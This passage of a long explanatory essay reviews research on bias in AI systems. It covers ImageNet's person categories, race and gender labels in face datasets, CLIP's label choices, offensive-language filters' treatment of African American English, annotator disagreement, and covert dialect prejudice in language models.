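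Gebru's objection was about decisions of this kind, and most of the evidence on harm supports her. *Gender Shades* had already cited research showing that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and run face searches on them, so even an algorithm with equal error rates would put more innocent black people at risk. British police chose the threshold, and the police in Woodruff's case ignored the footage. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl they searched. FAS notes that federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, citing more false matches in stores that served mainly black and Asian communities.

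LeCun was right about why the picture came out white, but his opening sentence is wrong if it means that biased data are the only cause, and he conceded in several later posts that they are not. He apologised for the tone of the exchange and left Twitter for a time. That same month, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a federal law governed its use. Two years earlier, Microsoft had cut its gap in sex classification to 1.5 points.

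## Labels for people in ImageNet and later image data

Microsoft's 2018 product chose between "male" and "female" far more accurately than its predecessor, but it still had no other options. Faults in a list of categories can remain however much the pictures improve. The best-known example is ImageNet, whose mostly Western photographs also led classifiers to miss many foreign bridegrooms. It held more than a million pictures under labels for people, and some of those labels were insults.

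### From dictionary to picture collection

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. Like a dictionary, it includes insults such as "loser" because people use them, and it defines these words without applying them to anyone.

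That changed in 2009, when the ImageNet team attached photographs to the nouns, a process described by Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. The team searched for each noun on several image search engines, adding related words and translations to get more variety. Only about one result in ten was right, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check them. Each worker saw a category's name, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed it. The team added a picture to the collection once enough workers agreed. According to Yang and colleagues, the work involved over 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate pictures. The resulting collection had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of person.

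The workers checked whether a picture matched a word, but nobody checked that the word's meaning could be seen in a picture. The team removed nouns that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive or derogatory, but many insults were not marked. It also required more agreement among workers for categories that were hard to see, such as "philanthropist". This kept out some pictures but not all, partly because people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows something. If five workers must all accept a doubtful picture, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of doing so, about 24 of every 10,000 doubtful pictures will get in.

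ImageNet's pictures of people were often stereotypes. Under "Bahamian", it mostly had people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and the workers who checked them could agree only on those.

### "Excavating AI" and ImageNet Roulette

Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these categories to public attention in September 2019 with the essay *Excavating AI*. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". Other categories included "debtor" and "snob". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show the difference. Crawford and Paglen compared this labeling to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character.

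They also built a website, ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photograph of themselves. A face detector found the face, a model trained only on ImageNet's person categories chose a label, and the site returned the photograph with the label attached. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the site "a provocation" that let the training set "speak for itself". When the label was insulting, the model was reproducing the kind of label it had learned, not malfunctioning.

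The site showed what a model would learn from these categories, but it didn't show what products were doing. Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. However, anyone had been able to download the full collection for ten years, and Crawford and Paglen noted that outsiders cannot see how companies label the people in their private collections.

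Their larger claim was that there is no easy technical fix, whether by "shifting demographics", deleting offensive terms or representing skin tones equally. They argued that every choice of categories is a political act. ImageNet's own researchers had by then spent a year attempting such a fix.

### Removing categories

Yang and colleagues had started work in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. They first asked 12 graduate students from four countries to flag every person category that might be unsafe, including any they were unsure about. The students flagged 1,593 categories. Some were offensive in themselves, such as racial slurs. Others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", were "sensitive", meaning that they could offend if misapplied.

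Yang and colleagues then asked online workers to rate how easily each remaining word brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "job candidate" 2.64. Half of the words scored 2.60 or less. The researchers recommended training only on words that scored at least 4.

| Stage | Person categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
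| After removing unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing those that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Only about one category in 18 passed both tests. The second test was imperfect, because a word can bring a picture to mind without describing anything visible. "Sister," for example, scored 4.6, probably because workers thought of their own sisters.

A further experiment showed that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a category makes sense. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories, with 700 pictures from each. It was only modestly more accurate on categories that were easy to picture (63.8 percent) than on the others (53.0 percent). It reached 89 percent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. No photograph shows such a person, but the search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, workers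 had accepted them, and the classifier had learned to recognise the artefacts.

### Balancing the pictures that remain

Yang and colleagues next had workers record the apparent sex, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures, drawn from 139 categories. Women were under-represented overall, and on average only 6.2 percent of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin. The share was 66.4 percent for "rapper". It was 51.9 percent for "first lady" because Michelle Obama held that position when the team collected the pictures.

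They proposed removing pictures rather than collecting more, since the same search engines would probably return the same imbalance. Their web tool would remove pictures of the over-represented group until the user had the desired mix. To protect privacy, it would also remove a tenth of the smaller group, so that users could not infer from a missing picture how workers had classified the person in it. A category with 900 pictures of men and 100 of women would shrink to 90 of each, or 18 percent of its former size. The tool could balance 131 categories by sex, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age, but only by one of these at a time, because balancing two at once would leave too few pictures.

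Balancing the pictures in a category such as "programmer" could weaken the association between the job and men. It would do much less for "debtor". Suppose a model trained on the original pictures labels 8 percent of dark-skinned strangers and 2 percent of light-skinned strangers as debtors, and after balancing it labels 5 percent of each group as debtors. Closing the gap is a gain, because the insult no longer falls mainly on one group. But the model still has no good basis for any of these labels, because a face shows next to nothing about what a person owes. Adding photographs of debtors from a hundred more countries, or correct labels from bank records, would not help, because the model would still have only a face to go on when it classifies a stranger. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, almost all of the error is noise, and the sensible remedy is to delete the category.

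ImageNet (2021) announced in March 2021 that it had deleted 2,702 person categories, leaving 130. The announcement did not mention the balancing tool. The deletion did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and Crawford and Paglen warned that removing such collections also makes it harder to trace their influence on later systems. Still, deletion achieved more than their essay had suggested it could, because a model trained on the remaining 130 categories cannot assign anyone the label "loser".

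### Race labels that disagree

Data sets made to test fairness also have problems with their categories. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four collections of faces that use nearly the same racial categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. In such collections, annotators usually decide a person's race by looking at a photograph. Khan and Fu trained a classifier on each collection, assuming it would learn the rules the annotators had followed, and tested each classifier on all four collections.

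| Collection used for training | Pictures | Different people | Accuracy on the same collection | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |

Diverse data, in the sense of more individuals, did help. LAOFIW has half as many pictures as BFW but 12 times as many individuals, and its classifier did better on the other collections. But every classifier was less accurate, on average, on the three collections labelled by other people than on its own collection.

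To find out whether more faces would remove the disagreement, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Except in LAOFIW, classifiers trained on thirds of the same collection agreed with one another more, on average, than classifiers trained on the four whole collections did, even though each had far fewer examples. Khan and Fu concluded that the collections use conflicting rules about who belongs in which category. The evidence is suggestive, but photographs in the same collection also share a style, which could explain some of the extra agreement.

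Agreement also varied by category. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the four classifiers averaged 0.78 on faces labelled Black, 0.73 on East Asian faces, 0.65 on South Asian faces and 0.62 on White faces. Khan and Fu suspected that high agreement came from a stereotype rather than a sound category. To check, they collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians, and 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians. It was lowest for the Balochi of western South Asia, at 0.35.

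Adding Ethiopian and Sardinian faces would make the collections less narrow, but annotators would still have to assign each face to a racial category. Until they agree on how to do that, a developer who closes the performance gap between "Black" and "White" faces on one collection may still find a gap on another.

### Gender labels that agree

The collections agree far more on gender, but the categories they agree on are a problem. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in face analysis. The 33 that labelled individual pictures by race or gender all labelled gender, almost always as male or female. Only four documented how the annotators had decided, though lighting and camera angles were often described much more carefully. One database used the labels "male" and "attractive woman". Another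 allowed "unsure", which describes the annotator's difficulty more than the person's gender.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested five commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs of people who had described their own gender in a hashtag. The face analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people than on others, and none could classify anyone as non-binary. *Facing Identity* (2024) reports that different services often assigned different genders to the same photograph.

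For non-binary people, the error in this test is 100 percent however much data is used, because the right answer is not on the list. In the formula e(n) = f + c·n^(−a), the floor f is 100 percent and c is zero. IBM's Diversity in Faces had the same limitation, because its human annotators rated gender on a scale from male to female.

*Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) describes the gender binary as a tool of colonial power, and *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) notes that it erased other genders that indigenous and non-Western societies had recognised. If a company collects faces from those societies and labels each one male or female, its images become more diverse, but it also applies one culture's categories to more people.

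According to *Facing Identity*, Giggle, an online platform for women, used face analysis to decide whether a new user was a woman before letting her in. A wrong answer could keep a woman off the platform, which is an allocative harm as well as a representational one.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as an incomplete set of labels and notes that the 2019 study proposed new ones. Adding a label makes a correct answer possible, but a program would still have to guess from a face how people think of themselves, and two people who look alike may describe themselves differently.

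Sony's FHIBE avoids guessing by relying on participants' descriptions of themselves. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that Sony accepted these descriptions as given because nobody can check them against a photograph. Self-description also limits coverage. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas. Self-description is also impossible when a company collects pictures from the web without contacting the people in them.

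### Categories that users write themselves

The makers of the collections discussed so far fixed their lists of labels in advance. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, lets any user write a new list, so no one can make it safe just by deleting categories from a database. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports tests by OpenAI's researchers of how the choice of labels affects the model's results.

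"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" (2021) reports a test in which the image model CLIP chose among 21 labels for each of 10,000 faces from the FairFace dataset. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, three related to crime, such as "thief", and four were non-human, such as "animal". CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14 percent of the faces categorized as Black and to fewer than 8 percent in every other racial category. It gave a crime-related label to 24.9 percent of White faces, 24.4 percent of Indian faces, 16.4 percent of Black faces and 1.3 percent of East Asian faces.

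People under 20 were the most likely to receive either kind of label. The researchers therefore added one more option, "child", and ran the test again without changing the model or its training data. The table shows the share of faces that received a crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | Original list | List with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
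| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The change comes from how CLIP chooses a label. It gives each label a score s for how well it fits the picture, then computes the label's probability by dividing its exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over the whole list. Suppose a boy's picture scores 2.0 for "thief" and 1.8 for "white man", and the other labels score too low to matter. CLIP chooses "thief", which has a probability of 55 percent. If "child" is added to the list and scores 4.0, CLIP chooses "child" instead, with a probability of 80 percent, and the probability of "thief" drops to 11 percent.

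However, the score for "thief" is still 2.0. Adding a category gives the model a better answer to choose but doesn't remove the association it learned from the web, and a user whose list leaves out "child" will get the old result. The researchers also reported the second run only by age, so their results don't show whether the differences between racial groups narrowed.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the web with one trained on 2 billion. Both models were tested with the same list of labels, which included "human being" and several degrading options. With the larger dataset, the share of black women's faces for which "criminal" was the top label rose from 21.2 to 41.3 percent. For black men, the average probability of that label rose from 0.22 to 0.65. A list with more ordinary labels would probably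 have produced lower figures, but the choice of labels cannot explain the increase between the two models.

The effect of more data also seems to depend on the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2024 study of 14 models trained on the same two collections. In some large models, moving to the bigger collection made the label "criminal" 65 percent more likely for black men and 69 percent more likely for Latino men. In some smaller models, it made such labels less likely. The paper cites another study, which found that hateful content was more common in the bigger collection. A collection five times as large may therefore not be more diverse in any way that helps, and may contain a higher proportion of the captions from which models learn such insults.

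### The case for keeping group categories

Categories for people cause trouble, but without them nobody can measure discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru could find the high error rate for darker-skinned women only because they had labelled every portrait by sex and skin type. Yang and colleagues decided not to publish their ImageNet labels for sex, skin colour and age, because a wrong label could distress the person in the picture. They acknowledged that outsiders would therefore be unable to compare error rates between groups.

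Scholars of race disagree about whether to keep racial categories. Khan and Fu report that Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes recommend replacing them, because societies have used them to stigmatise people and fairness research may entrench them. Alex Hanna and colleagues reply that researchers cannot ignore race, because other people's beliefs about a person's race affect how they treat that person. Scheuerman and colleagues criticise the databases but also conclude that race is still a necessary category, because systems built without attention to it have produced disparities.

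Developers can avoid much of the conflict by using group categories to test a system but not as outputs. A program can recognise farmers without labelling their race, but an auditor needs to know whether it recognises farmers from some groups less often than others. *FACET* (2023) provides 32,000 pictures for such tests, showing 50,000 people in roles such as farmer and hairdresser. Many of these roles match ImageNet categories. Expert annotators recorded each person's apparent gender presentation, skin tone and age group, and these labels are public, unlike those of Yang and colleagues.

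Even inaccurate group labels reveal more than no labels. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 25 and 5 percent, and annotators assign 15 percent of each group to the other. If the people they misplace are typical of their groups, the measured rates will be 0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 5, or 22 percent, and 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 25, or 8 percent. In general, a share m of wrong labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2m, which here reduces it from 20 points to 14. An auditor with no labels would see only the average error rate of 15 percent. However, Khan and Fu's results cast doubt on the assumption that misplaced people are typical of their groups. Annotators disagree most about particular kinds of people, such as Ethiopians, and a system could fail those people especially often without the error rates for the broad categories showing it.

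Finer categories would help with that, but they need more data. FHIBE's designers aimed for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which is about 40 people per group in a dataset of 1,981. If a system errs on 10 percent of a group, an error rate estimated from 40 independent cases has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. With four groups of about 500, it would be 1.3 points. More diverse data are useful here because every additional person from a small group makes its error rate easier to measure.

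The best source for a label also depends on the question. An annotator's impression is reasonable evidence when the concern is that a shop guard or police officer will treat people according to how they look. It is poor evidence of gender identity or ancestry, for which self-description is better. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because they considered racial categories unstable, but skin type alone would not show whether a system treated dark-skinned Tamils and Nigerians differently.

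People can also use labels collected for an audit to train a system that picks people out by group. Scheuerman and colleagues cite China's use of face analysis trained to identify people who look Uyghur. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. FHIBE's terms forbid training on its pictures except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias, but they offer little protection if a government ignores them.

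## Offensive-language labels and African American English

Deleting a category helps when the category is an insult, as "loser" was in ImageNet. "Offensive" is a reasonable category, but people disagree about which posts belong in it. Websites train filters on annotators' judgements of earlier posts, so a filter learns the annotators' misunderstandings along with their knowledge. Diverse data here means labels from annotators with more varied backgrounds. Much of the research concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many African Americans use, though not all do and not in every situation.

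### How a filter learns what is offensive

To build an offensive-language filter, a team collects posts, shows each one to several paid annotators, and combines their answers into one label, usually by majority vote. Annotators often see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. The filter then learns which words and phrases tend to go with the label "offensive".

The same words can be friendly in one community and abusive in another. In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him", and some speakers greet friends with a form of a racial slur that remains offensive when outsiders use it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested such phrases on Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 percent.

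If annotators who don't know a harmless dialect phrase usually mark it as offensive, the filter will learn to do the same. More labels from annotators who don't know the phrase either would only reinforce the error, as with the invented firm's hiring records.

The choice of posts can cause a similar error even when annotators make no mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier research in which the names of identity groups became false signs of toxicity because they appeared disproportionately in abusive examples. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a detector could link African American English with abuse in the same way, even if every label were right. One collection that Sap and colleagues studied began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and 77 percent of its 24,783 tweets were labelled "offensive".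 Adding ordinary posts in the dialect should help with this part of the problem if annotators understand them.

### Labels and classifiers in 2019

Twitter did not record its users' race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues inferred dialect with an existing program. The program had used census figures on race and 60 million tweets with known locations to learn which words are typical of African American English and which of "white-aligned" English. It estimates the probability that a new tweet is in African American English. These estimates correlated only weakly (0.21) with users' self-reported race, but the researchers mainly needed them to identify dialect.

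They applied the program to two widely used collections of labelled tweets, which Thomas Davidson, Antigoni-Maria Founta and their colleagues had built. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The last column shows how often each classifier gave the label "offensive" or "abusive" to tweets that did not have it.

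| Training collection | Dialect of the tweet | Accuracy | Wrongly classed as offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Davidson | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Founta | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Founta | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on dialect tweets than on other tweets, even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the dialect tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive. Annotators had labeled so many dialect tweets offensive that a prediction of "offensive" usually matched their label. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore hide the classifier's worse treatment of dialect tweets.

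The difference also appeared outside the two collections. On a separate set of 56 million tweets, the Davidson classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7 percent for dialect tweets and 18.5 percent for white-aligned ones. For tweets by people who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. The smaller difference is unsurprising because many African Americans do not tweet in the dialect.

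These comparisons assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally offensive on average. Sap and colleagues acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. But the error rates in the table do not depend on that assumption, nor do the paired phrases, which mean the same thing. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

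### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues next tested whether knowing more about a tweet would change annotators' judgements. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

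| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. A sentence of context changed many labels even though the pool of workers, about 75 percent of them white, stayed the same. Some of the annotators' error therefore seems to come from missing information about each post, which is comparatively easy to provide.

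The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate, because it had no independent standard of offensiveness. Some workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, and if so, they might also excuse real abuse written in the dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that such hints can strengthen annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

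### Whose judgements differ

Another remedy is to recruit different annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. If this over-representation explains the labels, a more racially diverse group of annotators should produce different ones.

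*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 641 Americans, 85 percent of them white and 13 percent Black. Each rated the same 15 posts, of which five were in African American English, five were vulgar and five were anti-Black. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist attitudes.

Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A second study used 571 posts and six annotators per post, two of whom were Black, and again found no effect of the annotator's race. Conservative annotators, however, rated dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

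Participants who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. For the dialect posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09, so those beliefs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings (0.09² is about 0.008).

Recruiting annotators by race alone may therefore leave the labels for dialect posts much the same. But the result is weaker evidence against recruiting dialect speakers, because some Black Americans don't speak the dialect and neither study compared speakers with non-speakers. The five dialect posts in the first study also contained no swear words, although words such as "ass" are among those that most mislead filters.

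### What a majority vote discards

Even if speakers of the dialect do judge posts differently, a majority vote can remove their judgements from the training data. Suppose that every speaker calls a certain post harmless and everybody else calls it offensive. The post gets the label "harmless" only if speakers form a majority of its panel. With five annotators chosen at random and a share q of speakers among all annotators, the chance of this is

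10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the chances of drawing exactly three, four and five speakers. The table gives the result for panels of five and two other sizes.

| Speakers among all annotators | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |

If speakers of African American English make up 20 percent of the annotators, they decide about 6 percent of the labels. Hiring more annotators per post lowers that share, because a larger panel more closely resembles the whole pool, in which speakers are a minority. Representative data don't help either. If speakers made up 13 percent of annotators, as Black participants did in *Annotators with Attitudes*, they would have a majority on fewer than 2 percent of five-person panels.

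Real groups are less uniform, which gives a minority more influence than this calculation suggests. Suppose 60 percent of non-speakers and 10 percent of speakers find the post offensive. A panel of five non-speakers will label it offensive 68 percent of the time. If 20 percent of annotators are speakers, a random annotator has a 50 percent chance of finding it offensive (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10), and a panel of five drawn from this pool has the same chance of labeling it offensive. With 40 percent speakers, the panel's chance drops to 32 percent. More diverse annotators can therefore change many labels when non-speakers are already divided, but few when nearly all non-speakers misread a phrase.

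### Many ratings for each conversation

DICES, a dataset from Google researchers and university colleagues, keeps every rating instead of only the most common one. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had people judge whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe, for example because they were hateful or misleading. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers sought equal numbers of raters from 12 combinations of age and race. They later excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same answer. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

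The raters' majority label differed from the label given by Google's safety experts in 34 percent of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30 percent of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Either side could be wrong, since raters may miss a danger that experts have learned to recognise, and experts may apply a company's policy to something that most people would accept. The majority labels alone don't show whether 5 or 45 percent of raters agreed with the experts.

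Collecting this many ratings is expensive. The 104 raters in DICES gave 36,400 overall judgements, enough to cover 7,280 conversations with five raters each. Only 23 of the raters were Black, so if half of them call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points. DICES can show a consistent difference between groups across hundreds of conversations, but it provides less reliable evidence about any single one.

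Researchers have used DICES to test language models as well as to study disagreement. *SimBench* (2025) includes the larger part of DICES, with raters from India and the United States, in a test of how well language models predict how a group of people will divide on a question.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to choose annotators by community. A team could use a program like the one from 2019 to find posts in African American English and send them to people who speak it. *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests including speakers, or people who understand that the dialect's words are not inherently toxic. This works best when the disagreement is about meaning. Someone who knows that "his ass" means "him" is better informed than someone who does not, so the second person should not outvote the first. It works less well when people understand a post equally but disagree about whether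 it goes too far, because speakers disagree about that too. Choosing annotators this way also gives a small group much of the unpleasant work of reading abuse.

The second remedy is to keep the spread of ratings and train the filter on it. The label becomes a share y, such as 0.5 when half of the annotators find a post offensive. If the filter predicts a share p, a common penalty for its error is

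−[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals y. The filter thus learns to give 0.5 to a post that divides people and perhaps 0.95 to a plain threat. If it had learned from majority votes, both might have counted as simply "offensive". Another method is to predict each annotator's answer separately. Aroyo and colleagues describe a model by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and others that does this, using one shared network for all annotators, and report that it improved hate-speech detection.

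The share of annotators who label a text offensive can be the same for very different texts. If only the targets of a coded insult recognise it, and they make up 20 percent of annotators, its share is 0.2, the same as for a mild joke that offends one person in five at random. To tell the two apart, the data must also record who objected.

The third remedy is to let users set the standard. A reader might choose a strict or lenient filter, or choose whose judgements count. In a digital jury, one form of this idea, a model predicts how different annotators would vote, and the user or the platform chooses the mix of annotators. A speaker of the dialect could then read friends' posts without a filter hiding them. But personal settings only control what each user sees. Someone with racist beliefs could choose a jury that lets anti-Black posts through, and the people those posts target would still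 be affected by how other readers respond to the posts.

Of the three, choosing annotators who know the dialect seems the most direct way to correct mistaken labels. The other two are better suited to disagreements that remain among people who understand the words. They can also be combined, since users can hardly choose a standard that was not kept in the training data.

### A filter still has to decide

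One objection to keeping annotators' disagreement is that a filter must either remove a post or keep it. Someone therefore has to turn 0.5 into a decision, and a majority vote at least does so by a simple rule.

One reply is that the rule should reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose that hiding a post from someone who would not mind it is three times as bad as showing it to someone it offends. If a share p of readers would take offence, the expected harm is p if the filter shows the post and 3(1 − p) if it hides it, so the filter should hide the post only when p exceeds 0.75. It would show the post with a share of 0.5 and hide the threat with a share of 0.95. A platform can change this threshold openly, whereas a majority vote fixes it at 0.5 before training begins and leaves the result to whoever was on the panel.

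Besides removing a post or leaving it up, a filter can put a warning on it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human moderator. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends systems that explain a post's possible implications to moderators instead of giving them only a score. This would help with posts that annotators disagree about, but large platforms have too many posts for people to read them all, and a moderator who does not know the dialect could repeat the annotators' mistake.

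The objection is correct that keeping the ratings does not settle whose view should prevail. A platform still makes a value judgment when it sets the threshold at 0.75 or counts only dialect speakers' votes on dialect posts. But it makes that judgment after the data is collected, when users and critics can examine it.

### What language models infer about speakers

Large language models learn from far more varied text than these filters do, including plenty of African American English. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models judge a person by dialect when the text doesn't mention race. The study adapted an old linguistics experiment in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker.

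The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and unpaired tweets in each. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to different adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, the logarithm of the ratio would be log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average over many tweets means the model associates the adjective more with the dialect.

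All 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with negative traits. The associations most resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported about African Americans in 1933. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable adjectives, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable ones. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that non-standard writing alone did not explain the effect.

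The dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models matched its speakers more readily with jobs such as cook or guard than with professor or psychologist. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for the dialect and 62.1 percent for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for the dialect and 22.8 percent for standard English. No real trial works like this, so the figures don't estimate harm in court, but they show that a representational harm can turn into an allocative one when a model helps to choose among people.

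Larger models predicted the next words in African American English text more accurately, but they were more prejudiced against the dialect's speakers. A model can learn both a dialect's grammar and other writers' contempt for it from the same collection of text. More text in the dialect would therefore improve a model's comprehension without necessarily changing what it infers about the speaker.

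Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, mostly changed what models said openly about race. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models associated with African Americans improved from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The adjectives for speakers of African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Human feedback thus widened the gap between open and hidden stereotypes by improving the open ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the hidden stereotypes persisted because common feedback datasets contain no examples that train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

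### Retests on newer models

Later tests still found the bias in models up to the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects with the same content. He ran the tests between January and March 2026.

| Question about the text or its author | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version, in points | Models that moved in this direction |
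|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first row is the easiest to defend, because the ratings might reflect what most employers regard as professional. The toxicity and intelligence ratings cannot be defended this way, since the two versions had the same content. When Törnberg signalled race with a name instead of dialect, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. He suggests that developers had corrected for names, which auditors often test, but had missed dialect.

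Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models score the 2,019 paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias generally grew when a model scored both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52 percent larger. Naming the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons increased the bias further in DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's small GPT-4 model. Human annotators in the 2019 study had become more lenient when told the dialect, but the same hint cannot be relied on to correct a model.

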